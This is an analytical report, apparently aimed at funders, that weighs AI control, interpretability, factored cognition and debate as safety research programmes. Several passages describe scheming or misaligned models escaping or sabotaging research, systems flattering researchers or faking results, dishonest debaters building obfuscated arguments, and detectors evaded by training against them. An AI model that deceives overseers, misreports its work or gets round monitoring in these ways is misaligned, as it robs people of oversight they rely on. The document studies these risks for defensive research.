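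The final premise can fail because of how the developer responds. If a developer trains a model until a deception detector stops flagging it, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way the detector misses. Shah and colleagues therefore warn that training against an interpretability tool makes the tool unreliable as evidence of safety. Developers may have to keep some of their best detectors out of training, even though training against them would be the quickest way to improve a model's apparent behaviour.

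Shah and colleagues also expect interpretability to help in many areas or in none. If they are right, a funder should treat it more as a single bet with a large potential benefit, which suits hits-based giving, than as several separate chances of success.

### Control as a way of buying time

Control research assumes the misalignment that most alignment research tries to prevent, as *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* puts the contrast. Redwood Research, the organisation that proposed the agenda under that name, is mainly concerned with the first AI systems useful enough to transform research or the economy. The chain has three premises:

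1. Developers can prevent these early systems from causing a catastrophe even if they are misaligned, at a cost that developers will accept.
2. The systems still do useful work under the restrictions.
3. People use that work, and the time gained, to make later and more capable systems safe.

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* defends the first premise partly by arguing that control is easier to evaluate than alignment. To evaluate control, developers only have to measure what a system is able to do, without finding out what it is trying to do. The paper adds that developers can start using safeguards now and improve them through repeated testing.

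The weakest premise in the case for control is that people will use the time well. Control could succeed completely during the early period and still make no lasting difference if the next generation of systems can't be controlled and nobody has learned to align it.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) criticises control on this point in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. In his deliberately simple model, transformative AI systems of roughly human ability arrive first and superintelligence comes later. He thinks superintelligence will very probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved certain hard technical problems. Control deals with deliberate scheming in the first stage, and Wentworth believes most of the danger lies elsewhere.

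In the path to disaster that he considers most typical, a company asks an early system that isn't scheming to solve the alignment of superintelligence. The system produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company cannot test the solution without building a superintelligence, and its researchers, who have worked only on weaker systems, do not notice the flaw, so the company goes ahead. In some variants, the system flatters the researchers by arguing that their favourite ideas will work. In another, someone examines the system with clever tools and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, but its solution is still wrong. That variant weakens the case for interpretability too.

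Wentworth thinks control still fails with more stages, because each generation of AI would have to solve the alignment of the next. He also expects that little of what researchers learn about early systems will carry over to superintelligence, and says most control researchers agree.

Buck Shlegeris, one of control's main proponents, accepted this as a reasonable account of control's limits, but was not convinced that it justified giving control less than about 20 per cent of all safety research effort. He thought it clearly valuable to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, and said that sceptics bore some of the burden of showing otherwise. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of control, and thought its techniques would probably reduce risk from moderately superintelligent systems. He admitted that he had never justified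 in detail a numerical estimate of the problem's importance.

Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. A funder who wants to use their exchange has to take a position on this disagreement.

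A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* put numbers into Wentworth's model. They assumed a 10 per cent risk in the first stage and a 99 per cent risk in the second, so humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.9 per cent. In their example, spending a billion dollars on control halves the first risk and raises the chance of survival to 0.95 per cent. Spending it on alignment lowers the second risk to 98 per cent and raises the chance of survival to 1.8 per cent. The commenter concluded that both were good investments. That may be true, but under these assumptions the gain from alignment is 18 times as large, and even perfect control would raise the chance of survival only to 1 per cent.

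This result depends on the assumed risks. The commenter supposed that each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving the stage it addresses, so money does more good in the stage with the higher risk. Someone who thinks early scheming is the greater danger would get the opposite ranking. Control's defenders also dispute the model's assumption that control does nothing about the second stage. If controlled systems did enough sound research to bring the second risk down from 99 to 98 per cent, control would have the larger benefit as well.

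Bowkis and colleagues give Wentworth some support on whether that research would be sound. They conclude that even without scheming, automated alignment research could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments. Training rewards an AI agent for work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. In other fields, later experiments would expose many of these errors, but in alignment a company might deploy a dangerous system first. The argument is based on how training works and supported by examples of current models overselling or faking results, most of which are still fairly easy to catch.

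Defenders of control have a better answer than Shlegeris's first reply. They don't expect control to work alone. One, replying under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, quoted the original proposal's statement that safety with wildly superintelligent AI would require alignment or some other method that looks inside the system. Another said that controlled systems could help people build AI that is not yet superintelligent but is trustworthy and capable enough to take over safety research, so they would not need to solve the alignment of superintelligence themselves. Helping to build such AI would be a much easier task, though someone would still have to judge whether it could be trusted with that research.

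Other critics worried that control could do harm. If controlled systems do useful research, companies may use them to build superintelligence sooner. A defender replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options during that period. Control might even help safety research more than capabilities research if scheming systems would otherwise hold back more on safety, but the commenters did not settle whether they would. Preventing small disasters might also leave the public complacent before a large one. But control may catch a system attempting something harmful, and that evidence could make people more cautious.

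Wentworth's argument is strongest against funders who spend heavily on control and little on checking what controlled systems produce. Factored cognition and debate are attempts to do that checking. Progress on either would strengthen control's weakest premise, that people can check this output, so a funder who supports them has more reason to support control as well.

### Google DeepMind's division of roles

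Shah and colleagues describe how one developer combines the programmes. Their first line of defence is training, which uses judgements supplied by oversight. Within oversight, they plan to concentrate on debate because its theoretical properties let researchers study parts of it before superhuman AI exists. They mention iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling as related methods but do not give them the same priority. Control is the second line of defence, and interpretability supports both lines.

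These choices partly reflect timing. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they prefer methods a developer could quickly add to its existing way of building models. For that reason they leave out some long-term theoretical work, though they say it still deserves investment. An outside funder might do more good by paying for work the developer doesn't plan to do than by copying the developer's priorities.

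Even a perfect judge would not guarantee an aligned system. In their plan, Shah and colleagues distinguish two sources of misalignment. A system may learn the wrong behaviour because its training rewarded the wrong thing, or it may pursue an unwanted goal in situations unlike those in its training. Better judgements from factored cognition or debate mainly address the first. Developers need further methods for the second, such as training on a wider range of cases.

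Control is a backup for when training fails to produce a safe system, so it reduces risk less when training is more reliable. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that training produces a system that would cause a catastrophe, and control would prevent half of those catastrophes. Control then reduces the risk by 10 percentage points. If progress in debate cut the chance of such a system to 10 per cent, the same control measures would reduce the risk by only 5 points. Better oversight can therefore make control less valuable as a backup but more valuable as a way to get trustworthy research from AI systems. Which effect is larger depends on whether a funder is more worried about early systems committing sabotage or about them doing bad alignment work.

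Shah and colleagues describe their plan as a research agenda with many unsolved problems, so including a method doesn't mean that Google DeepMind will adopt it. But the plan does suggest which methods the company is interested in using. Debate and control have clear places in it, while a funder of factored cognition has less reason to assume that Google DeepMind would accept that method's safety tax.

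### Overlap between factored cognition and debate

The low priority of factored cognition matters less if debate research already covers much of the same ground. In the debates that Buhl and colleagues describe, the debaters repeatedly narrow the argument to a smaller problem, so they explore a single branch of a decomposition and the judge settles only the last question on it. In Ought's thought experiment, the first three layers of helpers would handle over a million subquestions. Factored cognition may need answers to all of them, whereas a debate over the same tree visits three and relies on the opponent to choose the branch with the error.

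Both programmes therefore need people to be able to split hard judgements into small claims and check them. They still use these claims differently, but less so than before. In the newer form of debate that Buhl and colleagues consider, one system breaks its case into subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each.

A grant to either programme may thus also help the other. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that only experts can judge, to see which oversight methods help non-experts most. The tasks and expert answers from a study of factored cognition would work equally well in a study of debate. If the study found that people were no better at judging the small claims than the whole task, the case for both programmes would be weaker.

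A funder could mistakenly count this shared benefit twice. Suppose factored cognition and debate each have a 20 per cent chance of producing a reliable oversight method, and a developer needs only one. Adding the chances gives 40 per cent, but the chance that at least one works is 36 per cent if their successes are unrelated, and only 20 per cent if they succeed or fail together. A funder can avoid this mistake by comparing the total risk with and without the grant, whichever programme it is filed under. As long as others fund debate, the extra value of factored cognition comes from cases where it works and debate fails, for instance when a debate opponent overlooks a flaw that a worker assigned to that part of the question would find.

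## Tractability of factored cognition: what experiments have shown

The best guide to a programme's tractability is what earlier work on it has achieved. Since 2018, researchers have tried splitting up film reviews, novels, medical papers and a puzzle with over a million steps. Most of these experiments test capability, meaning whether splitting a task gives better answers. A few test safety, meaning whether an overseer who could not do the whole task can tell when to trust the result. A system may be capable enough to answer 95 per cent of questions correctly, but its overseer may have no way of telling which answers are wrong.

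### Ought's experiments with people

By July 2018, Ought had released two prototype programs for factored cognition, Mosaic and Patchwork (Ought, 2018). By December, several people could work on one question in Mosaic, and Ought had written a lighter app called Relay. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said the early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research background. By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week.

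Participants in Ought's experiments at first split up tasks and produced answers. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), they then switched to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. This moved the experiments from capability towards safety.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) directly tested whether people with little context can check an expert's argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the method rejected the whole claim.

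Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and collected 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, in which quotations supported subclaims and subclaims supported the claim, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, classifying 69 per cent of all the claims correctly. With quotations alone, it classified 65 per cent correctly.

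These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rule for combining the estimates, and the threshold they had to meet, after seeing the data. Under another setting that Ought reports, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought's staff also wrote the claims, with instructions to choose ones that suited two-level arguments. Most importantly for a funder, the experiment did not show that two levels work better than one. Hard tasks would need many levels, so factored cognition is of little use if extra levels don't help.

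Ought also examined the nine false claims that the method accepted under a middle setting. In eight of them, judges did not notice that evidence was missing. One claim, for example, was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a Chinese ban. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was pleased about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The opposing expert could add only quotations, and no quotation stated the flaw. Ought proposed letting opponents make their own claims, but had not yet tested this.

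### Novels and medical papers

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. The people training it compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so they never had to read the book. Without splitting the task this way, each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much.

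Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on more than 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 on more than 15 per cent, though on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. This is mainly evidence about capability, but it has some bearing on safety because people who saw only parts of a book gave feedback that produced sensible summaries of entire books. However, the study measured the quality of the summaries and did not show whether someone who saw only those parts could have identified the bad ones.

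The whole-book summaries also scored well below the individual steps, because mistakes at each level were passed on to the levels above. More training at the upper levels did not solve this. A model trained only on each book's opening passages and the summary combining them did about as well as one trained on the full tree of summaries.

Ought then used AI models in place of its human workers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) worked on Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant, which answers questions about scientific papers. Their method starts with a simple split of the task. A developer compares the program's answers with known correct ones, traces each error to the step that caused it, improves that step or splits it further, and tries again.

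On test questions not used in development, accuracy at describing the placebo in a medical trial rose from 25 to 65 per cent, though the test had only 20 cases. Accuracy at describing how well patients kept to their treatment rose from 53 to 70 per cent, on 135 cases. Splitting the task made errors easy to locate. In 51 cases the original program wrongly said that a paper didn't mention whether patients had kept to their treatment, each time because it had picked the wrong paragraph to read.

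The placebo study gives less support to the idea that a program should split a task the way a person would reason about it. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, the program followed the developers' own method of identifying each group of patients and asking what it received. The developers combined this with a cruder method that asked the question about every paragraph of the paper separately. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 per cent, almost entirely because of the cruder method. A simple keyword search scored 94 per cent on the same task, but only 10 per cent on describing the placebo.

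Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answers while improving the programs. Their results therefore show that splitting helps a developer repair a system when the right answers are known. The reviewer of the dam report has no right answer to compare with.

### Whether the written steps explain the answer

Checking a model's reasoning reveals little about its answer unless the reasoning led to that answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes this more likely. It compared three ways for a model to reason about 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes its steps in one go. In an intermediate version, it writes and answers subquestions, still in one go. In the factored version,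 it answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.

To test whether the model's final answer depended on its stated steps, Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted mistakes into them. The answer changed 9.6 per cent of the time with ordinary reasoning and 33.6 per cent with factored reasoning, so the model relied more on the steps when it had answered them separately. They also added misleading hints to the questions, such as a user's suggestion of an answer. The hints lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points with ordinary reasoning and by 3.6 with factored reasoning.

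In the intermediate version, the model wrote and answered its subquestions in one context, and the hints lowered its accuracy by 16 points, more than with ordinary reasoning. The protection against hints therefore seems to come from using separate contexts, because writing the reasoning as subquestions was not enough.

Factored reasoning was less accurate than ordinary reasoning, at 81.8 per cent against 86.0. This is a rare measurement of how much accuracy factored cognition gives up for safety. A developer might accept a loss of four points for reasoning that is easier to trust, but the loss could be larger on harder work. The model dates from 2023, and it answered 72.8 per cent of the questions correctly with no worked examples and no written reasoning. The study tested whether the steps influence the answer, which safety requires, but it had no human overseer and so did not test whether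 a person reading the steps would catch more errors.

### Long tasks split among many model calls

By 2025, researchers were splitting much longer tasks. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model. The model writes code to inspect the text, cut it up and send pieces to copies of itself or to a smaller model, which can split their pieces further. In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the main model and sent pieces to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

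The benefit of splitting work among helpers depended on the task. On a test that asked for every pair of entries in a long list that met some condition, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 43.9 when it could use code but had no helpers, 58.0 with one layer of helpers and 76.0 with three. On research questions that came with 1,000 documents, too much for GPT-5 to read at once, it scored 88.0 with code but no helpers and 91.3 with one layer of helpers. Most of the improvement over GPT-5 alone on these questions came from storing the text outside the model.

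Extra layers can also lower performance. When Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder, an open model, its score on questions about computer code fell from 66 without helpers to 44 with three layers. The model often wrote faulty code, and each new layer passed the faults on.

Even stronger models had difficulty finding the right way to split a problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7 per cent. With helpers it solved 50.6 per cent overall, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0 to 5.6. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6 per cent and the mathematics score to 32.0.

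*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* removed this difficulty by supplying the plan. Researchers at Cognizant, a technology company, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call received the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy, and made a single move. The system finished without an error. This is strong evidence that models can carry out a plan reliably, but they did not have to find the plan themselves. In a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers, the researchers also had models choose how to split the problem, and described the results as promising.

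Both studies test capability, since the researchers scored the answers against known solutions. The Cognizant paper also argues that small steps would make AI easier to audit and that independent helpers would find it harder to collude, but it doesn't test either claim.

### How errors accumulate

If each step is 99 per cent reliable and errors are independent, a task that requires 100 steps to all be correct succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and one that requires 1,000 succeeds about 0.004 per cent of the time.

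Voting can restore most of the lost reliability. Cognizant's researchers kept asking for answers to a step until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k).

When p is 99 per cent, requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 37 to 99 per cent. For a million steps, a lead of three votes gives only a 36 per cent chance of success, but a lead of four gives 99 per cent and needs just over four answers per step on average. Voting works best on very small steps. When each helper handles a long piece of work, two helpers will rarely produce exactly the same result, and the cost of reaching agreement grows exponentially with the length of the piece.

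The formula assumes that helpers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of the errors are shared by all helpers, so that each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of a shared error. Voting can't correct these errors, so the chance of completing the chain is at most about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. Voting still allows a chain ten times longer at the same reliability, but extra votes can't lengthen it further.

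Shared errors appeared even in the Towers of Hanoi, where the steps are all similar. When Cognizant's researchers ran the same 10,000 sampled steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, some steps were unusually error-prone, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that very long or badly formatted answers were a sign of faulty reasoning, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

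Shared errors would be harder to filter out in an assessment of an AI system's safety. Ten copies of one model may share a mistaken belief and state it in a short, correctly formatted answer. If the model is misaligned, its copies may also mislead the overseer in the same way without communicating. Using different models or human workers should reduce shared errors, though they may still rely on the same faulty records.

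A language model can answer every subquestion correctly and still get the full question wrong. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and colleagues in which this happened for about 40 per cent of the questions whose subquestions the model had all answered correctly. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced that share, and newer models may do better. But a funder can't infer the reliability of the combined answer from the reliability of the parts, and has to measure both.

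### Judgements that need wide context

Some critics doubt that people can split the most important judgements into parts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition could be "fundamentally limiting" because it assumes that people or models can complete the parts separately. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A person checking the next summary up would also see only the proposal and have no reason to question it.

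This error might disappear if the model saw a few more pages. Wu and colleagues give a harder case, in which small signs of love or resentment build up over a whole book. Each sign is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the final summary. Ought found a similar problem in film reviews of only about 5,000 characters. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists looked convincing because the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats". Remarks throughout the review suggested that they were older, but the opposing expert couldn't fit these into a short quotation.

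The usual reply is that larger trees can carry more context. Ought expected deeper arguments to capture evidence spread through a text, and Wu and colleagues gave the model earlier summaries along with each new passage. An AI system could also search for connections by brute force. The 300 pages of the dam report form 44,850 pairs, and the system could check every pair for contradictions, including page 212 and the wiring diagram. GPT-5's improvement on the test about pairs of entries suggests that this is becoming practical. But to find a flaw that shows only when three pages are read together, the system would have to check about 4.5 million combinations, and a theme spread over 50 pages would involve far too many combinations to search.

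*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) offers a more ambitious, theoretical reply. It proves that any problem a computer can solve has a recursive decomposition, and that the context needed at each step can be exponentially smaller than the whole computation. Doubling the context at each step roughly squares the length of the computation the system can handle. The need for wide context is therefore no barrier in principle for a machine that can store intermediate results and return to them.

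However, the theorem does not guarantee that the steps will be meaningful to a person. Any computation can be split into single processor operations, as the Cognizant paper points out, but checking one of them would tell a person nothing about whether the dam is safe. Factored cognition needs pieces small enough to check but large enough to understand. The theorem also does not show how to find a good decomposition, which was the difficulty in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics problems.

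Information can also be lost between steps. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that solve a subproblem in a separate context and return only the answer. If the subproblem is whether each water-level sensor is reliable, the answer "yes" omits the fact that the sensors share a cable. Follow-up questions can recover such details, but only if someone suspects they matter. Until there is evidence on how often such details are lost in real safety work, the context objection is a good reason for a funder to assume that factored cognition will work on some tasks and fail on others.

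### What a further grant could test

Progress since 2018 has been much faster on capability than on safety. More funding for research on splitting long tasks would probably lead to further progress, but technology companies have a commercial reason to pay for that research. A funder concerned with safety would add more by supporting work on Ought's unanswered question of whether people with limited context judge better when an argument has more levels.

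A modest grant could pay for a much better version of the experiment. Researchers would need about 325 claims at each depth to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. At Ought's rate of judgements per claim, comparing a depth of one with a depth of two would take about 12,500 judgements, four to five times as many as Ought collected. The researchers should fix the rules for combining judgements in advance and use different people to write the claims and build the arguments.

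Testing deeper arguments with human judges would cost far more. In Ought's two-level arguments, each claim had about three subclaims. At that rate, an argument with five levels has roughly 150 steps, and 325 such arguments would need about 370,000 judgements. Researchers could have AI models with restricted context judge most steps and have people check a sample. They would then have to measure whether the models and the people make the same mistakes.

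The experiment would be most informative if the researchers planted known kinds of errors. Some could lie within a single step, others could be detectable only by comparing distant passages, and others could come from a false source used in several steps. One group of judges could see the separate steps, while another spent the same total time on the whole document with an AI assistant. Comparing the groups would show whether splitting the document into steps works better than ordinary AI-assisted review, and for which errors.

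Ought wanted to compare how systems built from visible steps and systems trained only on their final results improve with scale. *Ought will host a factored cognition "Lab Meeting"* lists this comparison among its research directions and also proposes using AI critics to automate evaluation. Such a comparison could measure whether the four-point loss of accuracy in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment shrinks or grows as models improve.

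The results could raise or lower a funder's estimate of the method's tractability. If judges caught more planted errors with each extra level, including errors that involve distant passages, the case for a larger programme would be strong. If accuracy stayed flat on film reviews and similar short texts, a funder should lower their estimate of the chance that the method will work on safety assessments, where the arguments are longer and the sources more tangled. If the method failed only on safety assessments, the result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have split them poorly.

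## Tractability of debate: theory and experiments

Researchers have studied factored cognition mostly by experiment, but debate also has mathematical theory about the conditions under which an honest debater should win. A funder can therefore ask how realistic those conditions have become and whether actual debates go the way the proofs predict.

### The first theorem

Irving and colleagues based their theory on computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a simple, fast program. Alone, this judge can settle only questions that it can answer quickly. If one AI system supplies solutions, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku. If two systems take turns arguing, and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any question that a computer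 could answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation took. Complexity theorists call this class of questions PSPACE.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many there are from 1 to 16. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven and Bob disputes it.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob picks 9 to 16.
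2. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16.
3. Alice says there is one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob picks the second pair.
4. Alice says 15 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and Bob wins.

Alice could have put her lie elsewhere, but two true totals can't add up to a false one, so the total for at least one half must be false. The judge adds a few small numbers and tests one of the 16 numbers. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first million or so numbers takes 20 rounds.

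But Bob had to know at every step which half was wrong. That is easy with 16 numbers but infeasible with numbers hundreds of digits long. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues presented the theorem only as an analogy for what trained systems might do.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, showed how much depends on that assumption. They had people debate physics questions before human judges, and first dealt with several simpler tricks. For instance, a dishonest debater could say something vague and decide later what the statement meant. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement and let the opponent question the copy. They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments.

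Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it has smaller prime factors but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none by choosing a number X and arguing that there is no such factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can say which, and splitting the claims further doesn't help.

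The same trick works in ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer. After doing this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied.

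In the dam case, the defender might split "the control software has no dangerous fault" into 1,000 claims, one for each part of the program. The opponent knows from experience that untested software of this size nearly always has a fault, but can only say that each claim has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being false. Someone defending sound software would present the same list. If one part is faulty, a judge who checks 20 at random will miss it 98 per cent of the time.

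Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make its conclusion wrong. They believed many important decisions lack such an argument, because experts' confidence often comes from experience they can't turn into steps a layperson could verify.

They thought iterated amplification had the same limitation, and it carries over to factored cognition. A system that checked every step would reach the faulty part of the dam software, but the tree for a hard question may have millions of steps. The overseer then has to check a sample, which will probably miss the fault, or let a model answer large subquestions without splitting them further. Like the opponent, that model may be sure that something is wrong but unable to say where. It can honestly report that each of the 1,000 parts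 is 99.9 per cent likely to be sound. If the faults are independent, the whole program has a 37 per cent chance of being sound. If exactly one part must be faulty, the chance is zero, but the model's answers about the individual parts are the same in both cases.

One advantage of factored cognition over debate is that the person splitting up a question normally has no reason to build an obfuscated argument, whereas a dishonest debater does. This advantage disappears if a misaligned model chooses how to split the question.

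### Two repairs and what they cost

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes doubly-efficient debate, in which one debater in effect writes out the complete argument, the other points to a faulty step, and the judge checks that step. The paper proves that the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. To train a model to draft contracts, for example, a developer would show a human rater only a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract.

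In return, the debater must be able to write out every step in a form that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a debater may be unable to do this, because an AI system may reach its answer by a short computation while the version that people could judge is too long for it to produce.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a single branch but changes the opponent's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to the size of his error. The debate continues on that subclaim, with larger rewards in each round, until a person judges the last subclaim.

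Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that one of them must be false, so he can consistently reject the main claim. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, but Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so she gains little. If she splits that subclaim in the same way, his estimate for the next one she picks is off by about one point.

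Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't exploit on average, using computation comparable to hers. When both debaters play close to their best, Alice answers almost every question correctly. The proof's two main conditions are that Alice knows the right answers to the subquestions she raises and that her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if flipping each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε flips the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε.

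They illustrate this with the medical literature on a drug. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that the drug works. If two of those eight, chosen at random, turn out to be worthless and count against the drug, the majority is gone. Each of the eight had a 25 per cent chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, one wrong step chosen at random is enough to ruin the proof. Each step then has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

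The difference matters because the average reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the decomposition. With three levels, that is 1/256 for arguments like the drug example and 1/100,000,000 for arguments like the proof. The judges' ordinary mistakes would probably obscure a reward that small. The bound on Bob's computation is also a difficulty, because it grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies it by about 84 million. Stability usually comes from many separate pieces of evidence, which increases q.

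When Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could make debate useless where it is needed most. For example, the case for the dam software is a chain of claims about sensors, cables and code, and a single failure can break it. The theory is also still changing, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient single-prover protocols for similar problems, so some of the benefit of this theory may go to a method that doesn't use debate.

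### Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment. The judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels, and two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to it. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

Later researchers moved to questions about long texts. They usually compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer, right or wrong, and nobody argues back. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the earliest short debates didn't help, but debate beat consultancy once the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models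 helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

It is less clear how much of this came from better judgement. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters were partly acting as a search tool. A search tool would still help the dam reviewer, who is short of time, but not a reviewer who has read every page and still can't tell whether the software is safe.

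### Experiments with nothing hidden

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these problems. Carro and colleagues say debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues found a possible reason for such mixed results. In their experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They tried five pairs of models and scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In three pairs, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, and in the other two it made no measurable difference.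 Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions cheaply before relying on debate.

In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more valuable kind of improvement in training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce them. But rebuttals added nothing, and one independent critique gave almost all of the benefit. A method with one critique and no reply is closer to AI-assisted review than to the long exchanges in the theorems. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals matter during training.

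Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 non-experts, asking them two-choice questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy made no significant difference. The researchers hid no document from the participants, though the debaters certainly knew more about the subjects.

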